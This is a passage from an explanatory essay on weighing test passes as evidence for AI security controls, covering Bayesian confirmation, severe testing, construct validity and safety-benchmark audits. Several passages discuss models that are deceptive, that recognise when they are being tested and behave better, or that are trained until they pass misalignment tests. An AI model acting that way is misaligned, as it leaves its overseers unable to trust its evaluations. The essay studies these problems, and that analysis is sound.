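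Voicu makes the same point about language models that map controls, and warns that a model can be 85 per cent accurate with a kappa of only 0.4. A kappa of 0.4 is 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so Voicu is too harsh in calling it barely better than a weighted coin flip, but it is much weaker agreement than a reader would expect from 85 per cent accuracy.

In a demonstration, Voicu had a language model sort 20 AI security controls by the job each does in managing risk. The model's agreement with a human expert was high (kappa 0.85). Agreement across four raters was 0.92, but this is weaker evidence because three of the raters were runs of the same model. Voicu then tested the model on eight pairs of descriptions that used nearly the same words, where one control assessed a threat and the other resisted it. The model told the two controls apart in only three pairs.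 Rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed about one in five of the model's labels.

The demonstration was small and involved sorting controls rather than tests, but the confusion it found is still worrying for taggers. The two invented controls differ in much the same way, since one requires the operator to measure harmful answers and the other requires the service to prevent leaks. A model that relies on vocabulary could easily tag a test to both.

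### What tags are good for

Tagging is still useful. Arief and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely say which requirements have tests, which have none and which clauses of a standard the current evidence supports. With tags, they can answer the first two questions quickly, as long as they read a tag as "someone thinks this test is relevant". Dreadnode's *Compliance* describes a red-teaming tool that shows what share of each framework's categories a test run touched, so that a low figure points to a gap. Reviewers can also use tags to find which tests to reread when a control changes. itemis, a software vendor, reports a study in which trace links made participants 24 per cent more efficient and led to 50 per cent more correct solutions, though some participants found the links confusing and asked for explanatory comments.

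Tag inflation first makes gaps harder to find. VNVSPEC records "inconclusive" for a requirement that should have a test but has none, and a single carelessly added marker removes that useful warning.

*NFR-to-Code Traceability in a Blockchain-IoT System* (Wang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of link. Two senior developers examined links between requirements and program files, and accepted one only if the file directly implemented the requirement. Files that were merely related were labelled "negative", and each published example comes with a short reason. Of nine security requirements, three had a true link and six had only related code. One of the six required protection against attackers who intercept communications. A tagger who went by topic would have linked it to the file that configured the communications, but that file did not turn on encryption.

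Readers can also dispute a written reason, which they couldn't do with a bare tag. For example, one of the three accepted links concerns a requirement that devices authenticate themselves with certificates or other credentials. The stated evidence is a file that loads a certificate for connecting to the blockchain. A reader could object that this certificate seems to identify the application to the blockchain, not a device to the application.

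To have any weight as evidence, a tag should record how the test relates to the control, why, and what failure the test would reveal. In the invented invoice case, the test covers one part of isolation, text replies about stored records. The reason is that the planted number exists only in B's store, so it can appear in A's session only if B's data crossed over. The test would reveal, for example, a database query that has lost its filter by customer. The failure entry is probably the most valuable, because an engineer can check it by removing the filter in a test copy and seeing whether the case fails.

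Suppose the operator's reviewers try to write such an entry for each of the 48 isolation cases that could have failed. For eight of them, the reviewers cannot name an isolation failure that the case would reveal. Five of the eight check that the service refuses to give out a public figure's home address. These five inherited the isolation tag from a privacy framework whose requirement only intersects with the control. The other three check that a session ends after 30 idle minutes, which an earlier version of the control required. All eight may be good tests of something else, and they keep their other tags. The isolation row should now read "40 passed, 12 undetermined".

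## How much should one pass raise confidence in the control?

The review of the invented service left 40 cases that bear on isolation and could have failed. A pass on one of these is evidence, but it may be very strong or almost negligible. Philosophers and statisticians have several ways to measure the strength of evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for assurance cases.

Let C be the claim that the control holds, and E the observation that the test passed. Then P(E|C) is the probability of a pass if the control holds, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of a pass if it does not. Bayes' rule combines these with P(C), a person's confidence before the test, to give P(C|E), their confidence after it:

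P(C|E) = P(E|C)P(C) / [P(E|C)P(C) + P(E|¬C)P(¬C)]

Suppose the operator starts at even odds, so P(C) = 0.5, and runs an easy test. A working service passes it 98 per cent of the time (the other 2 per cent are false alarms), and a leaky service passes it 90 per cent of the time. A pass should raise confidence to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52. On a harder test, a working service still passes 98 per cent of the time, but a leaky one passes only 20 per cent. A pass should then raise confidence to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.20) = 0.83.

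A pass raises confidence in the control only if it is more likely under C than under ¬C. A working control would be equally likely to pass either of the two tests, so they differ as evidence only in how likely a broken control would be to pass them. The extreme case is a vacuous pass, such as the 12 cases with the empty store. These would have passed whether or not the control worked, so both probabilities are 1 and confidence stays at 0.50.

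A pass on the easy test adds little confidence, but the test may still be worth keeping in the suite. A failure would lower confidence from 0.50 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.17.

### Three measures of support

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly evidence supports a claim. John Maynard Keynes proposed one in 1921. The statistician I. J. Good's measure came out of codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War, and John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published a third in 1952:

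- Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
- Good: log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]
- Kemeny–Oppenheim: [P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|¬C)]

The fraction inside Good's measure is the likelihood ratio. For the two tests, starting from even odds and using logarithms to base 10, the results are:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after a pass | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.09 | 4.90 |
| Keynes | 0.02 | 0.22 |
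| Good | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.04 | 0.66 |

All three measures rank the hard test far above the easy one, but they require different judgements. Keynes's measure depends on the reader's starting confidence. Someone who started at 90 per cent would move to 98 per cent after the hard test, and the Keynes score would be 0.04 instead of 0.22. Good's score would stay at 0.69, because it does not depend on starting confidence. An operator could therefore publish a likelihood ratio and let each customer multiply it by their own starting odds. To use Good's formula, the assessor must also estimate P(E|¬C). Bloomfield and Rushby value this step because it requires thinking about the contrary case. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure puts the same ratio on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for irrelevant evidence.

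These measures are different from confidence in the control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the firmness of a claim (its probability given the evidence) from the relevance of the evidence (how much it changed that probability). A reader who is 90 per cent confident before seeing a pass on the easy test is 91 per cent confident afterwards, and nearly all of that confidence comes from what they already believed.

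Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a disease that affects 1 per cent of people and a test that never misses it but gives a false positive for 10 per cent of those without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, yet the probability is still only about 9 per cent. People given such problems answer 85 per cent on average. One explanation is that they report how strongly the evidence points to the disease instead of how probable the disease is. Someone reading a row of passes could easily make the same mistake about whether the control holds.

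Deciding how strong the support must be is a separate matter, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for it.

### How would a broken control behave?

P(E|¬C) is hard to estimate because "the control does not hold" covers many different faults. The invoice case will almost always fail if the invoice query no longer filters by customer, but it will almost always pass if the service leaks only uploaded files or leaks in only one session out of a thousand. P(E|¬C) is the average probability of a pass across all such faults, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the missing filter has four-fifths of the weight, the average is about 0.20 and the invoice case is the hard test, whereas if it has a tenth, the average is about 0.90 and the same case is the easy test.

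An engineer who removes the filter in a test copy and sees the case fail has therefore learned only that the case detects that one fault. Mutation testing with many realistic faults could estimate the average chance that the case misses a fault, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the chosen faults represent those likely to occur.

*Calibrating alignment evals* complains that alignment tests, which check whether AI models behave as their developers intend, come without a stated sensitivity, meaning the share of real faults they catch. It argues that a 97 per cent pass rate means something very different at 60 per cent sensitivity than at 99 per cent. The difference is modest when estimating how common faults are. With no false alarms, a 3 per cent failure rate would imply faults in about 5 per cent of cases at the lower sensitivity and 3 per cent at the higher. The difference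 is much larger when interpreting a single pass, because the probability of a pass when the control does not hold, P(E|¬C), is 0.40 at the lower sensitivity and 0.01 at the higher.

A pass can also lower confidence. Good described a case in which seeing a black raven makes "all ravens are black" less likely. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black. The second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Someone picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so if the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.50 to about 0.09.

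A careless tester could make the same mistake in an isolation test. Suppose a case passes if the security log contains no blocked requests. A working filter occasionally blocks a stray request, while a service that has lost its filter blocks none. A pass is therefore more likely when the control is broken, so it should lower confidence in the control.

### Support does not follow implications

Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that claim entails. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. If it is the ace of hearts, it must be red. But learning that it is an ace doesn't make it more likely to be red, because half of all cards are red and so are half of the aces.

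A pass can make one safe build more likely without raising confidence in the control. Suppose the service is running one of four builds, each equally likely. When asked for another customer's invoice, builds 1 and 2 reply "no record found", and builds 3 and 4 reply with a blank. Builds 1 and 3 keep all customers' data apart, while 2 and 4 leak uploaded files. The test looks for "no record found", and it passes. The probability of build 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but so does the probability of build 2, which leaks. Confidence in isolation therefore stays at 0.50.

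A pass can also raise confidence in a whole control without raising confidence in every part of it. Suppose isolation holds exactly when invoices and uploaded files are both safe, each has a 0.5 chance of being safe, and the two are independent. If the hard test checks only invoices, a pass raises the probability that invoices are safe to 0.83, and the probability that the whole control holds from 0.25 to 0.42. The probability that files are safe stays at 0.50, so confidence in the whole control cannot exceed 0.50 until somebody tests the files, however many invoice tests pass.

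In the encyclopedia's business example, a company's rising revenue supports the claim that revenue rose throughout its sector. It may also be evidence that a particular rival's revenue did not rise, since the company may have taken the rival's customers. Similarly, if one engineer had only a week to secure both invoices and files, very thorough protection of the invoices might suggest that the files got less attention.

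Bloomfield and Rushby offer two solutions. When a claim has several parts, an assurance case can require strong support for every part. Alternatively, the assessor can use the probabilities to measure support for the useful claim itself. For the four builds, the second method shows no support for isolation, because the pass left the probability of isolation unchanged.

### Why a different kind of evidence adds more

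Now suppose the operator has one pass, E₁, and wants to know what a second, E₂, would add. There are two ways to write the probability, given E₁, that the control holds and the second test passes:

P(C|E₁,E₂) × P(E₂|E₁) = P(E₂|C,E₁) × P(C|E₁)

Dividing both sides by P(E₂|E₁) × P(C|E₁) gives

P(C|E₁,E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C,E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second pass multiplies confidence in the control. The numerator on the right can't exceed 1, so the factor is large only when the denominator is small, meaning that the second pass would surprise someone who knew only about the first. The second pass must also be likely if the control holds, since otherwise the numerator would be small too.

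Suppose the service has passed the hard test, so confidence is 0.831, and the operator then asks it the same question about a different invoice. A leaky service that passed the first time will probably pass again, say 95 per cent of the time. If a working service passes 98 per cent of the time, a second pass raises confidence only to 0.835. A different kind of check, such as an analysis of the code that looks for queries with no customer filter, might miss only 20 per cent of the leaky services that passed the first test. A clean result from that check would raise confidence to 0.96.

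The 40 remaining isolation cases are variants of five templates, eight to a template. Treating them as 40 independent easy tests would multiply the odds by 1.09 forty times and give a confidence of 0.97. If the eight variants of each template always pass or fail together, they count as only five tests, and the confidence is 0.60. The correct confidence is probably between these two values, but the dashboard doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

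Evidence from different methods is not always independent. If the testers and the code analyst work from the same list of data stores, both will miss any store that is not on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers assurance for AI systems with physical bodies, warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to claims. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004), she counts a result as a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. Her minimal requirement in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) is that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if testers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. By her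 1996 definition, which *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes, a pass is severe to the extent that such a pass would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false.

That requires a low P(E|¬C), the denominator of the likelihood ratio. When a working service nearly always passes, a severe test is much the same as one with a high likelihood ratio. The two approaches differ slightly on the easy test. Under Bayes' rule, passing it raises confidence by two percentage points. Under the principle that *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) calls weak severity, passing it provides no warrant for a claim that would probably have passed even if false.

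Mayo belongs to a school called error statistics, which judges a test by how often its procedure would lead to mistakes. It disagrees with Bayesians partly about the goal. Mayo distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one. If the invented service's engineers have an excellent record, a Bayesian may reasonably start with high confidence in their isolation control, but an error statistician will still want to know what anyone did to look for a leak.

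Error statisticians and Bayesians also differ over broad claims. Error statistics works best on a precise local error, such as a missing filter on invoice queries. It may work less well for more general hypotheses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's worry that it would split science into scattered experimental findings. Bayesians can assign a probability to a claim as broad as isolation, but only by guessing how plausible each kind of fault is. For a tag on a test case, Mayo's narrower question seems more useful, because an engineer can answer it by introducing the fault.

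The sharpest dispute is over whether results that could have happened but did not should affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose a researcher tests a true hypothesis, checks the data after each new observation and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5 per cent level. The chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis within 50 observations is 32 per cent, and a researcher who could continue indefinitely would be certain to reject it eventually. Error statisticians conclude that the stopping rule weakens the evidence. Many Bayesians conclude that it makes no difference, because they accept the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the actual data under each hypothesis matters.

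Bayesians often use the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the different versions of each hypothesis. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) challenges them to explain how it can provide a strong test if it cannot probe for errors. A Bayesian reply in *Error and Inference* (2011) sees no reason why it would fall short of severity, and cites results showing that it settles on the true model as data accumulate. When someone fixes two precise hypotheses in advance, the chance that the data will favour the false one by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee fails if someone picks a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen.

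Mayo's approach and the Bayesian one both require knowing how a test suite's passes came about. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo requires auditing the whole testing context, including unreported parts, for biased selection. A Bayesian needs the same information because P(E|¬C) must be based on the process that actually produced the pass.

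### Adjusting the system until it passes

Suppose the invoice case fails and an engineer adjusts the service until it passes. The engineer may find the missing filter and restore it, or may only reword the model's instructions until it stops printing the planted number, which leaves the leak in place. If each rewording gives a leaky service an independent 20 per cent chance of passing the hard test, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. A leaky service is then nearly as likely to pass eventually as a sound one, so the pass should raise confidence from 0.50 to only about 0.53.

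The engineer changes the service in response to the test, so even a Bayesian who ignores stopping rules has to use a higher P(E|¬C). The dispute about stopping rules doesn't affect this conclusion, because it concerns a researcher who collects more data about something that stays the same. The gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired are probably a real example, since the gates did much worse on kinds of damage that had not guided the repairs.

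One critic made this argument in 2025 about the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, the document that reports their pre-release tests. As the critic read it, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, used the results to guide further training and released a version once it passed enough of them. Such a process guarantees that the released model passes most of its tests. A model that had merely learned the test cases would pass, and so would a deceptive one that recognised when it was being tested. The critic kept wondering whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model were deceptive, that is, whether P(E|¬C) was close to P(E|C). The critic doubted that Claude 4 was deceptive, but very little of that doubt came from the card.

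Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment replied that they had not handled most of the behaviours this way. They had trained directly on some, such as refusing harmful requests, but much of the testing was adaptive and had no fixed set of cases. They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. But they conceded that they had not kept training and testing strictly apart, and that adjusting a model until the best testers find nothing would eventually cause the same problem. They added that the assessment was never meant as a safety case. Their point about snapshots is a good one, because a deceptive model would probably have failed to get through every snapshot without a slip.

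A test can remain good evidence if developers hold it back until the end. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with many ideas for training an aligned model, only 10 per cent of which work. Aligned models pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and misaligned models pass it 10 per cent of the time. If the developer trains a model to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, the probability that the model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another random idea, the first model to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Prior odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 give even odds.

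The difference is that each discarded model was tested only once and never adjusted to pass. The post compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, and pays the first person who looks up the answer.

The post concedes that real developers don't pick ideas at random, since earlier scores influence what they try next. It also concedes that passing a weak test is little evidence of a rare property. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to only about 2 per cent.

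A commenter also pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10 per cent, and a pass on the first attempt still gives a 50 per cent chance of alignment. But if the first nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only about 21 per cent, because nine failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A report of a pass should therefore say how many attempts came before it.

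It can still be right to train on a test, or to fix whatever the test found. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* writes the result as

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

and points out that training can change both terms on the right. It may make the test useless, with a ratio of 1, or worse than useless, if misaligned models become more likely to pass than aligned ones. But if the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, even a useless test leaves the developer better off than the 50 per cent from holding it back.

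Likewise, if the invoice case reveals a missing filter, the operator of the invented service should restore the filter, because the repair makes isolation more likely. The case is worth keeping to catch the fault if it returns, but new evidence about isolation has to come from cases the engineers have not seen.

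## Does the test measure the property the control names?

Even a test case that the engineers have never seen can measure the wrong property. In the invented service, the invoice oracle searches for one planted number, while the isolation control covers all of customer B's data. Psychologists have long worked on this kind of mismatch, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and every test of them relies on something else, such as answers to a questionnaire.

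Psychologists call the property behind a test score a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that property. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explains it with an imaginary test called X. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at bad news.

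Cronbach and Meehl use further imagined findings to decide between the two explanations. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Inferring a useful claim from a measured one is open to rival explanations in the same way. Anyone who concludes from the 40 isolation passes that isolation works has to address the other possible reasons the tests passed.

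*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways such an interpretation can fail. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the property, as the invoice oracle does, or something other than the property can affect the scores. One form of the second failure is "construct-irrelevant easiness", where clues in the test help some people answer correctly without having the ability being tested. An AI model benefits from the same kind of clues when it behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

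Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, treats it as a property of the test itself, which is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Psychologists find the causal condition hard to check because they can't raise a student's anxiety without changing anything else. Engineers often can make such an isolated change. For example, they can remove the customer filter in a test copy and see whether the invoice case fails. The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet for a property like "harmlessness", which may be several separate tendencies under one name.

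The measurement theorist Michael Kane takes a more practical approach. Anyone who relies on a score should write out the argument that leads from the responses to the interpretation and then to the use, with the assumptions behind each step. More ambitious conclusions need more support. For the invoice case, the argument might go like this:

1. The reply lacks the planted number, so it contains none of B's data.
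2. This reply contains none of B's data, so the service keeps invoices apart whatever the customer types.
3. The test copy keeps invoices apart, so the live service does too.
4. The live service keeps invoices apart, so a clinic can safely store patient records in it.

Step 1 is not generally true, because a reply could list B's purchases without the number. Step 4 goes from invoices to a different kind of data with higher stakes, so a result good enough for a stationery shop might not be good enough for the clinic. Tagging a test case skips all four steps.

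### Kinds of validity evidence

Testers can support such an argument with several kinds of evidence:

- Content evidence shows that the test items sample what the property covers. A refusal test that consists only of blunt, one-line requests provides little of it, because people also hide harmful requests inside long stories.
- Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same property agree. If the search for the planted number and a human reader pick out the same replies as leaks, each supports the other.
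- Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not simply follow some other property. Safety benchmarks often have trouble here. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, cite a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general capability.
- Predictive evidence shows that the results forecast what happens later. A developer could compare the rate of harmful answers in its tests with the rate after release.

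In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark designers consider whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut that to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models and answered questions about each.

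Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) presented evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little basis for judging whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

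Bean and colleagues also recorded how the designers chose their items. In 12.3 per cent of the papers, every item came from easily available data, while 17.1 per cent used some random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Easily available items can have hidden peculiarities. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

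The decimal places make these percentages look more reliable than they are. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a version of kappa.

The review ends with eight recommendations. It advises designers to define the property precisely, state what the definition leaves out and measure any components separately. It also advises them to check whether unrelated skills affect the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks, for example, require answers in a set format, and a model can know the answer but get the format wrong. Other recommendations are to draw items that represent the whole range of the task and to report the known weaknesses of any reused dataset. Measuring components separately may be the most useful recommendation for safety controls, because a single name can cover several components.

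### One score, several properties

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether the widely used HELM Safety score, a Stanford leaderboard's average of five benchmarks, reflects a single property. They looked for "harmful refusal", their name for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of the benchmarks seemed to target it. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, which left too little difference between models to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 per cent.

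The data covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items, of which 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer scenario and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had graded every reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

If models do worse on one type of item, that type may measure a different property, or it may just be harder. To separate these explanations, the audit used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

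P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's refusal tendency, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. With a = 1, a model whose tendency equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, and one two units above it passes 88 per cent of the time. If refusal is one property, a single θ per model should explain its results on every item. If not, predictions should improve when each model has a separate θ for each type of item.

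Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They did this five times with different results hidden. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better, and the last column converts it into the probability that each version typically gave to what actually happened:

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability |
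|---|---|---|
| One θ, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One θ, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three θs, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven θs, by subject of the harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-part version beat the best single-property version all five times. The three-part and seven-part versions predict about equally well, so the data do not show how many properties there are. Stewart and colleagues prefer three because it is simpler.

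Copyright scores stand out most. Models' scores on direct requests correlate at 0.79 with their scores on longer scenarios, but their copyright scores correlate at only 0.45 with the first and 0.60 with the second. Stewart and colleagues say this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song can't recite it, so it passes the test without refusing anything.

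This matters when somebody compares two models by their HarmBench totals. Suppose both pass 266 of the 398 items, or 67 per cent. One passes all 100 copyright items and 166 of the 298 items that test other harmful requests, or 56 per cent. The other fails every copyright item and passes 266 of the 298, or 89 per cent. An operator who wants a model that refuses dangerous requests should choose the second, but can't tell that from the totals.

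The evidence that direct requests and longer scenarios measure different things is weaker. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two θs still predicted better than one in all five repetitions, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. But they compared against the basic form of the single-property version, because it is a special case of the two-property version. On the full data, switching from the basic form to the best one had reduced the log-loss by 0.148, about ten times the gap here. A better single-property version might therefore close the gap. Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that these are two distinct properties.

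The audit then compared developers. If refusal tendency alone decides the result, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated tendency and compared the two developers' models within each band. They set the threshold for flagging items so that random variation alone would produce any flags in only 5 per cent of simulated datasets. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on one overall score, but only one remained when they matched models separately on each of the three types of request.

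We would expect that drop if the overall score had paired models like the two in the example above, which have equal totals but would differ on every copyright item. The drop doesn't prove that the developers' models are otherwise alike, because the separate scores come from the same items that the test examines and can hide real differences between developers. Models from one company also share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less information than 21 unrelated ones would. All these results depend on HELM's two AI judges, since the audit did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method.

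An operator with a control that requires a model to refuse dangerous requests should report HarmBench results separately for each type of request and leave the copyright items out of the results for that control.

### How much depends on the scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a safety result depends on how the replies are graded. They used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. Each benchmark has its own prompts and scorer, meaning a judge model together with its instructions, grading scale and threshold. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded every reply, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

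Five scorers gave very different results on the same replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97 per cent of the replies unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45 per cent, HarmEval's 35 per cent and HEx-PHI's 29 per cent. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked 12 per cent.

In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, changing only the scorer altered a model's unsafe rate more overall than changing only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

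JailbreakBench's scorer was the most consistent across sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The study that compared the scorers attributes this to JailbreakBench's strict threshold. Part of the reason may be that the scorer marks few replies unsafe. A rate near zero has little room to vary, and a scorer that marked every reply safe would be perfectly consistent.

The choice of benchmark had little effect on which models ranked as the safest and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. Between these extremes, one model adapted for finance moved by as many as nine places depending on the benchmark. Buyers probably need the most help with the models in the middle, because few buyers would consider a model with its refusals removed.

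Khan and Hadfield-Menell also looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in ten categories of harm. For each category, they calculated how well different benchmarks agreed when ranking the models on that harm, and how well that ranking agreed with the rankings for other harms within the same benchmark. If "fraud" is a distinct property that the benchmarks share, the first number should be higher:

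| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
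| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass, and the last three fail badly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this result as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by their labels. They suggest that benchmarks agree on fraud or malware because people can define these harms concretely. In the weakest categories, the scorers disagreed most over borderline replies, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step help.

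Even the four passes are weak evidence that a benchmark can measure a specific harm. Three of the four have margins below 0.01. A model's rank on fraud is almost as closely related to its rank on other harms as to its rank on fraud in other benchmarks, which is what we would expect if every category measured a general willingness to comply. The models with their refusals removed probably also raise most of the correlations, because they rank near the bottom on almost everything.

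The privacy result shows the risk of using "privacy" as a tag. If an operator replaced one privacy benchmark with another, the models could rank differently even though they had not changed. Neither benchmark would necessarily have much to do with isolation between customers, since a request for help spying on a neighbour involves no other customer's records.

The measurement control in the invented service has a similar weakness. It requires a "rate of harmful answers", but on these figures the same answers could produce a rate of 12 per cent or 97 per cent, depending on the scorer. The documented method therefore has to fix the scorer as well as the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge model and its version, the grading instructions, the threshold and the results under other reasonable scorers. An operator who has stored the replies can produce those other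 results with fairly little work, without a new test run.

### Single turns and chains of proxies

Scoring is only the last step in measuring a safety property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a chain of proxies. Designers first replace an abstract property such as "safety" with a set of prompts, then replace a model's behaviour on those prompts with a score. Each replacement can lose information. For example, halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm users experience, and hardly anyone has checked how the two are related.

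The most common loss may be conversation. Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks test a model with isolated single exchanges, one message and one reply. Real users ask follow-up questions, rephrase requests and return to earlier subjects. In the invented service, a customer might first ask which suppliers are popular and then ask what each one charged last month, and a leak might appear only in the second reply. A suite of single questions could not find it. Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which give a leaked first name the same weight as a leaked medical history. They describe their counts as indicative, since people classified the benchmarks by hand. (They also criticise the narrow range of risks that benchmarks cover, which is a separate problem.)

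It is possible to write the chain out. Yu and colleagues do this for an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, which failed 0.6 per cent of HarmBench's copyright tests. They estimate that about 1 per cent of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.2 per cent of infringements lead to legal action, and that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, with average damages of $31,591 per case:

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

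They present this only as a rough illustration, and at least one of the figures is doubtful. The 1 per cent covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards on any subject, so it is presumably too high for copyright alone. But a reader can see that figure, object to it and replace it with a better one, which is close to what Kane recommends. A reader given only a pass rate of 99.4 per cent cannot do this.

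### Does behaviour under test represent behaviour in use?

AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. When a pass depends on the model's choices, the model may have passed because it recognized the test and behaved more carefully than it otherwise would. The evidence comes mainly from developers' system cards and from outside readers of those cards.

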